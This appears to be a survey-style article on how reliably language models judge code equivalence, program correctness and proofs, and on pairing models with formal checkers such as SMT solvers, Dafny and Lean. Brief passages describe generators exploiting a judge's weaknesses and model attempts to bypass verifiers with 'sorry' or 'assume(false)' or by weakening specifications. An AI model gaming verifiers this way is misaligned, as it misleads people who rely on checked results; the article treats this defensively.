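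Asking for a chain of thought barely helped in this benchmark. It raised o1-mini's score from 71.5% to 71.9% and lowered GPT-4o's from 65.0% to 62.5%. All the models are from January 2025 or earlier.

### Naming the change that matters

Newer models are almost perfect at judging whether small edits preserve a program's behaviour. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applies one to five automatic changes to each of 418 short Python programs. Five kinds of change preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable or inserting a block that never runs. Four alter it, such as exchanging + and − or "and" and "or". An inequivalent pair contains exactly one altering change, and at least one test must fail because of it, which proves that the programs differ. The evidence for equivalent pairs is weaker, since it consists of the design of the changes and passing tests.

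The researchers asked whether 4,500 pairs were equivalent. For the inequivalent half, they also asked which change was responsible:

| Model | Equivalent or not | Change responsible, all pairs | Only one change made | Five changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 100% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 94.0% | about 35% |
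| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 70.9% | 3.3% |

With only one change, a model can name it by finding the difference between the two texts. With five changes, it has to tell which difference affects behaviour. Mistral-Small-24B was bad at this, although its yes-or-no answers were nearly as accurate as those of the two strongest models. A developer who saw only those answers would overestimate how well it understood the code.

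The researchers also asked the models for the complete sequence of changes. GPT-OSS-120B did best with 39.3%, and no model exceeded 1.2% when there were five changes. These scores are less relevant to verification, because a model can correctly predict what two programs do without being able to identify the changes that turned one into the other.

Chain of thought made a large difference, unlike in EquiBench. It raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 88.0% to 99.6% at judging equivalence, and from 43.5% to 93.5% at identifying the responsible change.

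The near-perfect scores were on local edits to introductory programs, much like the renaming that was easiest in EquiBench, so they do not show that models can judge equivalence in general. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model tested on both benchmarks, scored 67.9% on this one but 55.3% on EquiBench, and 41.8% on the EquiBench pairs with removed code.

The bias towards answering "different" also persists. GPT-4.1-nano recognised 99.3% of SCRBench's inequivalent pairs but only 11.6% of the equivalent ones. The example in its prompt had the answer "no", but removing that example raised accuracy on equivalent pairs to only 31.2%. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) also reports that models call too many programs inequivalent, on a benchmark that includes cross-language pairs. This is the safer error for verification, but a model that rejects most correct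 rewrites is of little use for checking them.

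## How far a measured accuracy can be trusted

A model that judges programs can make two kinds of mistake, and a single accuracy figure counts them together. The model can accept a faulty program or proof (a *false accept*) or reject a correct one (a *false reject*). Papers disagree about which to call a "false positive". If the model is itself the checker, no later step will catch a false accept.

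### Models as judges of code

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 500 tasks based on C programs from the 2025 verification competition. In each task, the model had to decide whether a program has a given property, such as termination or the absence of memory errors. In half of the tasks, the program lacks the property. The models answered without extended reasoning.

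| Model | False accepts | False rejects | False accepts, 101–400 lines | False rejects, 101–400 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0% | 1.7% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.2% | 8.1% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.1% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 2.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 49.8% | 2.2% | 87.5% | 1.5% |

(Unreadable answers count as errors, which slightly inflates both rates.)

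In one run of all 14 models, Bayer and colleagues counted 1,069 false accepts and 148 false rejects. They had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the false accepts by cause. It attributed 44% to an overlooked edge case and 27% to a model that found the bug and then argued it away. One of the programs contains this loop, in which x is an unsigned integer:

```
if (x > 0)
    while (x != 0)
        x = x - 2;
```

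From 3, x goes to 1 and then wraps round to 4,294,967,295, the largest value it can hold. That number is also odd, so x never reaches 0. Mistral Large 3's answer included the wrapping but ended with the incorrect conclusion that x must eventually reach 0.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite bias. They showed five models short Python functions with a description in plain English and asked whether the code meets it. Every task had a correct and a buggy version. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and a fuller one also asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code. On the HumanEval tasks, the rates were:

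| Model | False accepts, verdict only | False rejects, verdict only | False accepts, full prompt | False rejects, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 84.1% |

The fuller prompt made the models stricter but no better at telling correct code from incorrect code. On the larger MBPP set, it cut GPT-4o's false accepts from 19 to almost none and raised its false rejects from 184 to 451. Of the models' explanations for rejecting correct code, 48% described a supposed flaw in the logic, often without an example of an input that would fail, and 14% relied on an unstated requirement. A few of these rejections may have been fair, since a one-sentence description can leave some cases unspecified.

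Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both studies. It accepted 16% of the faulty C programs and rejected 5% of the sound ones, but on HumanEval it accepted 2% of the faulty programs and rejected 26% of the sound ones. An error rate therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and set of programs, and a developer who changes any of these needs to measure it again. The error rate can also depend on who wrote the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that all the judge models it tested underrated code written by people.

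### Models as judges of proofs

Lean can check a formal proof, but training a theorem-proving model takes so many checks that waiting for them slows training. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof, without running Lean. One outputs a score for "valid". The other copies out the proof along with the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce, and counts as rejecting the proof if it predicts an error. The pair accepts a proof only if both models do.

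The pair correctly judged 87.8% of 68,932 candidate proofs and accepted 97.4% of the valid ones. Since 40.8% of the candidates were valid, these figures imply that it also accepted about 19% of the invalid ones. That error rate may be tolerable in a training signal, especially since Milikic and colleagues combine the predictions with actual results from Lean, but it would be far too high for checking a proof that someone intends to rely on.

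Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave 24 general-purpose models 300 short proofs in a simple logical language, half of them wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 97% correctly, and 94% when it also had to identify the first error. For o3, the figures were 92% and 82%, so it rejected some of the wrong proofs for the wrong reason. Weaker models gave the same verdict on most proofs. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 and scored 46%, less than the 50% it would have scored by rejecting them all. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84%, which must include at least two-thirds of the wrong ones.

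A judge can also score well by using a shortcut. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, wrote a simple rule for a benchmark of proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The rule labels a proof correct if the text contains a line of three dashes and the problem doesn't mention a triangle, and incorrect otherwise. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because models are bad at geometry and because the models that wrote the most correct proofs tend to separate sections with dashes. A judge that relied on such cues would lose much of its measured accuracy on proofs from another source.

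### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose a judge makes no mistakes in n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n
```

If 300 tests produce no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean run. By the same reasoning, 1,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million requires three million.

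The rate of false accepts should be calculated over faulty programs alone, because only they can produce false accepts. If 20% of 1,000 test programs are faulty, a run with no false accepts limits the rate to 3/200, or 1.5%. Many published rates are based on similarly small groups of faulty programs. Bayer and colleagues' percentages imply that their set contains about 48 faulty programs of 101 to 400 lines, so Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 17.2% has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way.

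The bound holds only for inputs that arrive with the same frequencies as in the test. Take a successor network that fails on just one of the 65,536 seventeen-digit binary numbers, the one made only of 1s. The chance that a uniform sample of 1,000 contains it is

```
1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^1,000 ≈ 1.5%
```

A tester would therefore see no failures about 98.5% of the time and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That conclusion is true, but the tester would still not know which number fails, or that any does. Random sampling would need about 196,000 draws for a 95% chance of including the failing number, three times as many tests as checking every number once.

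The bound also assumes that the labels are right. Lean's verdicts are reliable labels for formal proofs, but proofs in prose need human graders, who disagree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts use a 0-to-7 scale to grade 48 olympiad solutions with deliberately inserted errors. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time, but they still agreed with each other better than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades.

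### How many submissions were wrong to begin with

Someone who relies on a judge wants to know what share of the *accepted* programs are wrong. This depends on the share w of submitted programs that are wrong, as well as on the false-accept rate a and the false-reject rate r:

```
wrong share of accepted programs = w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − r))
```

Here is the result for 1,000 submissions with Claude Opus 4.7's overall rates from the C programs, a = 8.0% and r = 1.7%:

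| Submitted programs that are wrong | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 786 | 2% |
| 50% | 40 | 492 | 8% |
| 90% | 72 | 98 | 42% |
| 99% | 79 | 10 | 89% |

The judge is the same in every row, and its accuracy never falls below 92%. The first row matches the natural mix in the verification competition, where about 80% of the tasks have the property in question. The lower rows are closer to what happens when a model attempts problems it can rarely solve.

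Of Milikic and colleagues' candidate proofs, 61.7% were valid on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, but only 9.0% were valid on ProofNet, which is much harder for these provers. A judge that rejected every proof would therefore be 91% accurate on ProofNet. If the researchers' pair of models had the same error rates on both sets, about 11% of the proofs it accepted would be invalid on miniF2F and about 66% on ProofNet.

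*LemmaBench* (2026) tested models on research-level lemmas, and the models proved between 7% and 12.3% of the lemmas correctly. Human experts confirmed 67% to 83% of the proofs that a model judge had accepted.

### A hundred lemmas

Large proofs consist of many lemmas. If a judge is right about each lemma with probability 99%, and its errors are independent, the probability that it is right about all of 100 lemmas is

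```
0.99^100 ≈ 0.37
```

To have a 95% chance of making 100 correct judgements out of 100, a model would need an accuracy of about 99.95% on each. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of that accuracy takes about 6,000 tests with no failures.

The 37% chance of a perfect result assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If they cluster, so that the judge usually gets either every lemma right or many wrong, the chance is higher and could reach 99%. If the errors never coincide, it could be zero. In all these cases the judge averages one error per hundred lemmas. One false accept can invalidate the theorem, although some theorems would survive because the lemma has another proof.

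### Why repeated votes help less than expected

Voting is a natural remedy for a judge's errors. If those errors were independent and the judge were right 90% of the time, the majority of five judgments would be right 99% of the time. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports how judges did in practice on mathematical proofs in prose. The last column is calculated on the assumption that a judge's errors are independent and equally likely on every proof.

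| Judge | One verdict | Majority of five | Majority of five, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | 97.5% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% | 84.5% |

Noisy labels probably limit GPT-5's result, since human graders were only 90.4% accurate on this corpus. They cannot explain o3's result, which is well below that level. The more likely reason is that a judge tends to make the same mistake each time it grades a given proof, so voting cannot correct it.

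Some errors vary from one attempt to the next. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes two identical Lean statements that GPT-5.2 graded 10 and 2. Voting can remove such errors, as it did when Sultan and colleagues took a ten-sample vote on termination. In Milikic and colleagues' experiment, accepting a proof when three of five predicted traces were free of errors raised the feedback model's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Requiring four of five raised it by 2.3 points, probably because the stricter rule offsets the model's tendency to accept proofs too readily.

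Polling different models is of limited help because they share many errors. Most measurements of this overlap come from multiple-choice questions outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models in the panel could account for part of that shortfall. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, which a careful user would choose for a panel.

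These figures don't carry over directly to accept-or-reject verdicts. If two judges are both wrong about a program, they must have given the same verdict, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same programs. The closest evidence is from Mahdavi and colleagues, who averaged different judges' scores to select the best of several proofs. The averaged scores generally did no better than the best judge alone.

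### Generators that select for the judge's mistakes

All the rates so far describe programs and proofs that nobody had chosen for their effect on the judge. In practice, a system often generates many candidates and keeps one that the judge accepts. Suppose that a problem is too hard for the generator, so all 24 of its attempts are wrong, and that the judge accepts 8% of wrong attempts independently. The probability that at least one gets through is

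```
1 − 0.92^24 ≈ 86%
```

The user sees only the accepted attempt. For this problem the judge's 8% false-accept rate has become an 86% chance of a wrong result.

Mahdavi and colleagues found a case of this sort with two hard olympiad problems. For each problem, they collected 24 proofs by a weaker model, using methods that generate many attempts and select among them. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Its accuracy was 85.4% (41 of 48, though the paper prints 87.2%), yet every proof it accepted was wrong. Taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix this, nor did including a correct solution in the prompt. The researchers did not test unselected proofs of the same problems for comparison, so the experiment does not show how many of the seven errors were due to selection and how many to difficulty.

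Training a generator on a judge's scores applies the same pressure more strongly, because the generator can learn which features the judge rewards. It might learn to exploit the weakness reported in *QEDBENCH* (2026), where nearly every leading model asked to grade "proofs" of a false statement gave 0.9 out of 1 to solutions that invented algebraic facts to reach the required conclusion. A useful estimate of the false-accept rate must use the generator's output after selection, labelled by a source that played no part in the selection, and must be repeated whenever the generator changes.

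### Tests aimed at edge cases

A tester who knows something about the task can do much better than by sampling uniformly. The binary successor function shows what each method adds, because a conventional program can compute the right answers.

*Boundary-value testing* uses inputs at and next to the points where behaviour changes, such as zero, an empty list or the largest number of a given length. The largest number with seventeen binary digits is all 1s, so a single test finds the failure that 1,000 random ones would probably miss. But the tester has to know where the boundaries are, and a learned shortcut may have boundaries that are not in the specification.

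*Covering recursion depths* means testing every depth separately instead of relying on a random sample, in which long carries are rare. Seventeen-digit numbers have 17 possible carry lengths. A test set with a few numbers of each length, where that many exist, must include the number made only of 1s and 10111111111111111, which belongs to Zhang and colleagues' second class of edge cases. But results up to one depth don't guarantee the result at the next, and a failure may depend both on depth and on something else, such as where in a program the answer appears.

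*Property-based testing* checks a general law on many generated inputs, so it doesn't need the right answer for each. For example, the successor function must return a result larger than its input, and the shortcut's answer of 1000 for 1111 breaks this law. Language models can also write and run such tests. Bayer and colleagues cite an agent by Maaz and colleagues that does this for Python packages. The method misses wrong answers that obey the law, such as n + 2, and it misses rare inputs unless the tester weights the generator towards them.

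*Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, which can expose a faulty program that a judge has accepted. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further, so they can get past conditions that random inputs almost never satisfy. A fuzzer detects crashes, but it detects wrong results only if someone supplies a way to recognise them. For the loop that subtracts 2, it would report only a timeout. A fuzzer can also reach a line of code without testing every value that can occur there. Tracking which code an input reaches is of little use for testing the judge itself, because a neural network performs much the same operations on every input and has few branches to discover.

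A test set built in these ways contains far more edge cases than ordinary use does, so its average does not estimate everyday accuracy. The tester should report each group separately or weight the groups by how often they occur in ordinary use. The 3/n bound then applies within each group. If a model makes no errors on ten random carries of medium length, its failure rate for that length could still be as high as about 26%, by the exact formula.

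### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also decline to answer when it is unsure, leaving the case to a person or a slower tool. This works if its confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared models' stated confidence with their results on filling gaps in equational proofs. Many models were badly overconfident, so a user could not safely rely on the confidence they stated.

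The user can instead set the threshold from data. Milikic and colleagues chose a stricter threshold for their first model on a separate set of labelled proofs and applied it to the main benchmark. The stricter threshold lowered the pair's false accepts from about 19% to about 15% (again calculated from the accuracy and the share of valid proofs kept) and raised its false rejects from 2.6% to 6.3%. Passing the extra rejections to Lean instead would have kept the valid proofs among them.

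Such a threshold is reliable only to the extent that later submissions resemble the labelled set, and training a generator against the judge will change that resemblance. The threshold also doesn't catch errors that a judge makes with confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined science questions on which GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer. Each model's answers were also highly consistent across repeated attempts, with average self-agreement scores of about 0.85 and 0.78 out of 1. There were only 12 such questions, too few to estimate reliably how common this is.

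## Letting the model propose and a checker decide

When a model judges proofs, each extra attempt by a generator is another chance for a wrong proof to get through. A sound checker rejects every invalid certificate, however many it receives. A model can therefore propose guesses freely, but it has to supply a certificate and not only a verdict. Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, call this arrangement "guess-and-check" and note that its soundness comes only from the checking.

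### One loop from specification to proof

This loop doubles a number by counting down:

```
x = n
y = 0
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
    y = y + 2
```

The specification is that if n is an integer and at least 0 at the start, then y equals 2n at the end. To prove this, someone has to find a loop invariant that meets three *proof obligations*:

| Obligation | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Start | The invariant holds when n ≥ 0, x = n and y = 0 |
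| Step | If the invariant holds and x > 0, it still holds after one iteration |
| End | If the invariant holds and x ≤ 0, then y = 2n |

An SMT solver checks an obligation by searching for a counterexample, which is a set of values for n, x and y that makes the obligation false. If the solver proves that none exists, the obligation holds for all integers.

Suppose a model first proposes "y = 2(n − x) and x > 0", with the second half copied from the loop condition. The solver rejects this with the counterexample n = 0, x = 0, y = 0, where x > 0 is false before the loop starts.

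The model then drops the second half and proposes only "y = 2(n − x)". This is true before and after every iteration, and it meets the first two obligations. It fails the third, with the counterexample n = 0, x = −1, y = 2. The program can never reach that state, but the solver's only information about earlier iterations is the invariant, which is too weak to rule the state out.

The invariant "y = 2(n − x) and x ≥ 0" meets all three obligations:

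- **Start:** x equals n, so 2(n − x) is 0, which is the value of y. Since n ≥ 0, x ≥ 0 as well.
- **Step:** An integer above 0 is still at least 0 after subtracting 1. The new y is 2(n − x) + 2, which equals 2(n − (x − 1)).
- **End:** x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 together give x = 0, so y = 2n.

So the result is correct if the loop ends. To prove that it does, the model can propose x as a ranking function. Its value is positive at the start of every iteration and falls by 1 each time, so the loop runs at most n times.

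### Invariants checked by a solver

Kamath and colleagues built a tool called Loopy that prompts GPT-4 for invariants of C programs. Frama-C, a verification tool for C, turns each proposal into proof obligations and passes them to SMT solvers. The main test set had 469 programs, each with one loop and no arrays or pointers, and the researchers allowed 15 model calls per program.

| Method | Programs proved, of 469 |
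|---|---|
| Short prompt | 237 |
| Prompt with advice on writing invariants | 293 |
| The same, with wrong conditions filtered out | 383 |
| The same, with some calls spent on repairs | 398 |
| UAutomizer, without a language model | 430 |
| Either Loopy or UAutomizer | 461 |

Filtering GPT-4's answers made the largest difference. GPT-4 had often found the necessary conditions but scattered them over several answers or mixed them with wrong ones. Kamath and colleagues pooled all its answers and applied an older algorithm called Houdini. Houdini submits the pool to the checker, removes every condition that fails at the start or after a step, and repeats until none fail. For the doubling loop, the pool might contain x > 0, x ≥ 0, y ≤ n and y = 2(n − x). Houdini would remove x > 0 and y ≤ n, leaving x ≥ 0 and y = 2(n − x), which are enough for the proof.

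Loopy proved 127 of 169 programs with arrays, while UAutomizer proved 12. The model was weaker at finding ranking functions, which it also had to support with invariants. Loopy proved termination for 181 of 281 loops and UAutomizer for 236, though UAutomizer could not prove 19 of Loopy's 181. Each of Loopy's termination proofs came with a certificate, unlike the bare claims of termination that earned points in the verification competition.

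Some loops need a ranking function with several phases. One of the test programs does this, where either branch may run:

```
while x >= 0:
    x = x + y   or   x = x + z
    y = y + z
    z = z - 1
```

At first x may grow, but z falls by 1 in every iteration and eventually becomes negative. From then on y falls, and once y is negative too, x falls until the loop ends. Loopy found the ranking function [z; y; x], which lists the variables in this order, only after the researchers had described such functions in the prompt.

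Several later systems also assemble invariants from fragments of a model's answers. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. The model proposes one invariant, and UAutomizer checks in parallel whether the invariant always holds and whether the program's assertion holds assuming the invariant. If both checks succeed, the assertion is proved. In the paper's example, the assertion is that x never equals 700. The invariant that x is positive would be correct but would not rule out 700. The invariant that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 is enough to prove the assertion, because 700 is divisible by 7.

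The second test can also refute the assertion, even if the invariant is wrong. Adding an assumption only removes executions from consideration, so any violation among the remaining ones is real.

Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 programs from the verification competition, averaging 52 lines each. The best model, GPT-5.2, proposed an invariant that UAutomizer could verify for 710 of them, but UAutomizer could prove nearly all of the same assertions without help. The model's invariants let UAutomizer solve 21 more programs with a 60-second time limit but only one more with a 500-second limit, so on this set the model mainly saved time. It helped more on a separate collection of hard programs, where UAutomizer alone solved none within ten minutes and Quokka solved 24.

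### Code and proof in one file

In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the specification, code and certificate share a file. The doubling loop becomes:

```
method Double(n: int) returns (y: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures y == 2 * n
{
  var x := n;
  y := 0;
  while x > 0
    invariant y == 2 * (n - x)
    invariant x >= 0
    decreases x
  {
    x := x - 1;
    y := y + 2;
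  }
}
```

In Dafny, the `requires` and `ensures` lines state the specification, the `invariant` lines give the loop invariant, and `decreases` gives the ranking function. Dafny derives the proof obligations and sends them to an SMT solver. Verus does the same for Rust programs, where the proof must also cover machine-level details such as overflow.

Proof assistants ask for more explicit reasoning. In Lean, the function could be a structural recursion, with the specification as a theorem about it:

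```
def double : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => double n + 2

theorem double_spec (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => simp only [double]; omega
```

The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim holds for zero, then assumes it for n and derives it for n + 1. The commands after `by` are *tactics*, small programs that construct parts of the proof. `omega`, for example, handles simple integer arithmetic. As with termination arguments, Lean's kernel checks the result. Rocq and Isabelle also have tactics and a small trusted core.

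Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues use *vericoding* to mean generating both code and proof from a formal specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), they tested nine models on 2,166 to 2,361 tasks per language. In each task, the model receives a specification and fills in blanks for the code and proof. A script first checks the answer for attempts to bypass the verifier, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, or `assume(false)`, from which anything follows. The script also prevents the model from weakening the specification. The verifier then accepts the file or returns error messages, and the model gets up to five attempts, or ten on the hardest set.

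| Tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, by at least one of the nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| All tasks, by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| VERINA tasks, by at least one model | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| HumanEval tasks (CLEVER in Lean), by at least one model | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| Arithmetic on very large numbers, by at least one model | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

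Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single model in Dafny, and GPT-5 was best in Verus and Lean. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it is a fair measure of what a user with access to all of them could achieve, because the verifier identifies the valid answer. This count would be misleading if the models judged their own answers.

VERINA (189 tasks) and CLEVER (161 tasks) are Lean benchmarks. Their original versions ask the model to write the formal specification as well as the code and proof. Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specification, so their scores measure only the code and proof. The best scores by a single model were 15.3% on VERINA (Claude Opus 4.1) and 3.7% on CLEVER (GPT-5). All the models tested date from September 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

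Part of the gap between Dafny and Lean exists because Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a Lean proof has to spell out. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that the models had trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. They point out that a person working in Lean sees the state of the proof constantly, while the models saw it only once per attempt. The models wrote implementations easily and failed mostly on the proofs. Adding a plain-English description to the VERINA tasks did not help.

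Scores are higher when the code already exists. DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs with their invariants and other proof hints removed, and the model has to restore them. In June 2024, the best result was 68%. Bursuc and colleagues report 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 and about 96% when combining the results of all the models they tested.

None of these results shows that models can verify a large existing system. The vericoding tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines, and most involve a single function. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the DafnyBench results as progress on localized repair and says that the benchmark does not fully test proofs that depend on a whole repository. For such a proof, the model would have to find the relevant definitions and lemmas among many files, and changing one specification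 could break proofs elsewhere.

### Checking an agent's explanation

Developers often ask a model about code that has no formal specification, and the answer comes as prose. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, tried to check such answers by translating the explanation into formal claims. They first applied the method to 20 bugs in which a C++ program used a variable before giving it a value. A conventional tool had already detected each bug, and the agent had to explain its cause. The method has three steps:

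1. An agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash searches the code and writes an explanation.
2. Further calls to a model extract the sequence of relevant code locations and express it as facts in a fixed vocabulary. One fact might be that `data_` has no value at line 375 of a certain file, and another that its contents flow to `buffer` at line 2538 of a different file.
3. Soufflé, a conventional engine for the logic language Datalog, tests whether the facts imply that a variable without a value flows to a place where the program uses it.

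The researchers ran the agent five times on each bug and judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. Soufflé confirmed only 18 of these, mainly because the translation left out facts that were in the explanations. When the researchers repeated the translation five times and combined the facts, Soufflé confirmed 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. It confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations.

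This is a weaker guarantee than a proof in Dafny or Lean. Sistla and colleagues check whether an explanation's claims support its conclusion, but not whether the code supports the claims. If the model invents a data flow that isn't in the code, Soufflé will accept it as a fact. The researchers argue that formal checks would catch inconsistencies introduced by combining several translations. But the condition for these bugs is met whenever a suitable chain of facts exists, so an additional false fact can complete a chain but never break one.

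In a second experiment, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether 20 pairs of code fragments were equivalent. One pair differed only in the order of two tests:

```
for (i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)
for (i = start; i < len && str[i] != 0; i++)
```

The first loop reads `str[i]` before checking that `i` is within the string, so it can read outside the string's memory if `start` is too large. The agent overlooked this and called the loops equivalent. The extracted facts showed that the tests depend on each other in different ways, and Soufflé rejected the answer.

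| Agent's answer | Confirmed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | 2 | 6 |

All six errors the check caught were cases in which the agent had called different programs equivalent, which is the more dangerous mistake. But the check treats functions with different names as different and rejects any equivalence it cannot establish. A program that always returned "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors. The check did better than that only by confirming three equivalent pairs, and the researchers had chosen 15 of the 20 pairs because their analysis could handle them.

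### Checking code against a request

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, address the missing specification differently. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user's request is restated as a formal query that reads almost like English, such as `create bashrc file for user="foo"`, so that someone who cannot program can confirm it. Astrogator then works out what a generated program would do to a computer and compares this with the query.

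For the evaluation, the researchers wrote queries for 21 tasks by hand and had six models generate 1,260 programs. They determined correctness mostly by running the programs on virtual machines.

| Program | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (334) | 277 (82.9%) | 57 |
| Incorrect (926) | 70 | 856 (92.4%) |

Because 73.5% of the generated programs were wrong, some of the accepted ones were wrong too. Their share was about 20%, which is still a large improvement.

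Most of the false accepts come from one task, copying a file from one place to another on a remote computer. Without that task, the false-accept rate would be 2.4%. In 49 cases, Astrogator accepted a program that copied the file from the controlling computer instead. Such a program produces the right result if the two files have the same contents, and Astrogator lists this assumption in its output. Of the 70 incorrect programs, 61 would satisfy the query under assumptions of this kind, so the user has to read the assumptions as well as the verdict.

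Seven other programs did more than the user had asked, such as restarting a computer whether or not it needed a restart, which the query did not forbid. Whether a specification matches what its author meant is a separate problem from whether a program satisfies the specification.

Many of the false rejections were about trivial differences. In 22 cases, Astrogator expected the line `LC_ALL=C` to set an environment variable, but the program used `LC_ALL="C"`, which works equally well. Other false rejections involved a second valid path to the same program or features that Astrogator did not support.

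### The repair loop and its cost

A rejected certificate is often almost right, so most systems send the checker's complaint back to the model and ask for a correction. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which y has no defined value at the start:

```
x = 1
while x <= 10:
    y = 10 - x
    x = x + 1
```

The program must guarantee that y < 10 when it ends. GPT-4 proposed the conditions "y = 10 − (x − 1)" and "y < 10", which hold after every iteration but not before the first. When told this, it added "x = 1 or" to the start of both conditions, and the proof succeeded.

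Feedback to the model can include more than an error message. The earlier system LaM4Inv returns the solver's counterexamples, according to *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026). That paper introduces LORIS, which instead points out mistakes in individual steps of the model's reasoning.

Each round requires a call to the model and at least one run of the checker. On a sample of 50 programs, Loopy took an average of 186 seconds per program, including 120 for the model, while UAutomizer took 23. Repairs are worthwhile only if they achieve more than new attempts would. In Loopy, 8 new attempts and 7 repairs proved 398 programs, slightly more than the 383 proved by 15 new attempts. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), which combines OpenAI's o1 models and o3-mini with the solver Z3, stops after five rounds because earlier work had found that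 models start to repeat themselves.

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, claim to have a formula for how long such a process takes. They divide it into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and passing the SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and a failed attempt is simply repeated. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the whole process takes

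```
1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ
```

If δ is 0.5, for example, this gives 8 attempts. The process also finishes eventually with probability 1, provided that δ is above zero.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on assumptions that real systems are unlikely to meet. One is that δ is the same for every program. Suppose δ is 0.9 for half the programs and 0.1 for the other half. The average δ is 0.5, which would give 8 attempts, but the true average number of attempts is (4.4 + 40)/2, or about 22. If δ is zero for even one program, the average is infinite. Loopy's results suggest that success rates vary widely. With the short prompt, the share of programs it had proved began to level off after about eight answers, when roughly half were still unproved. If every program had the same chance of success, the share would level off only near 100%.

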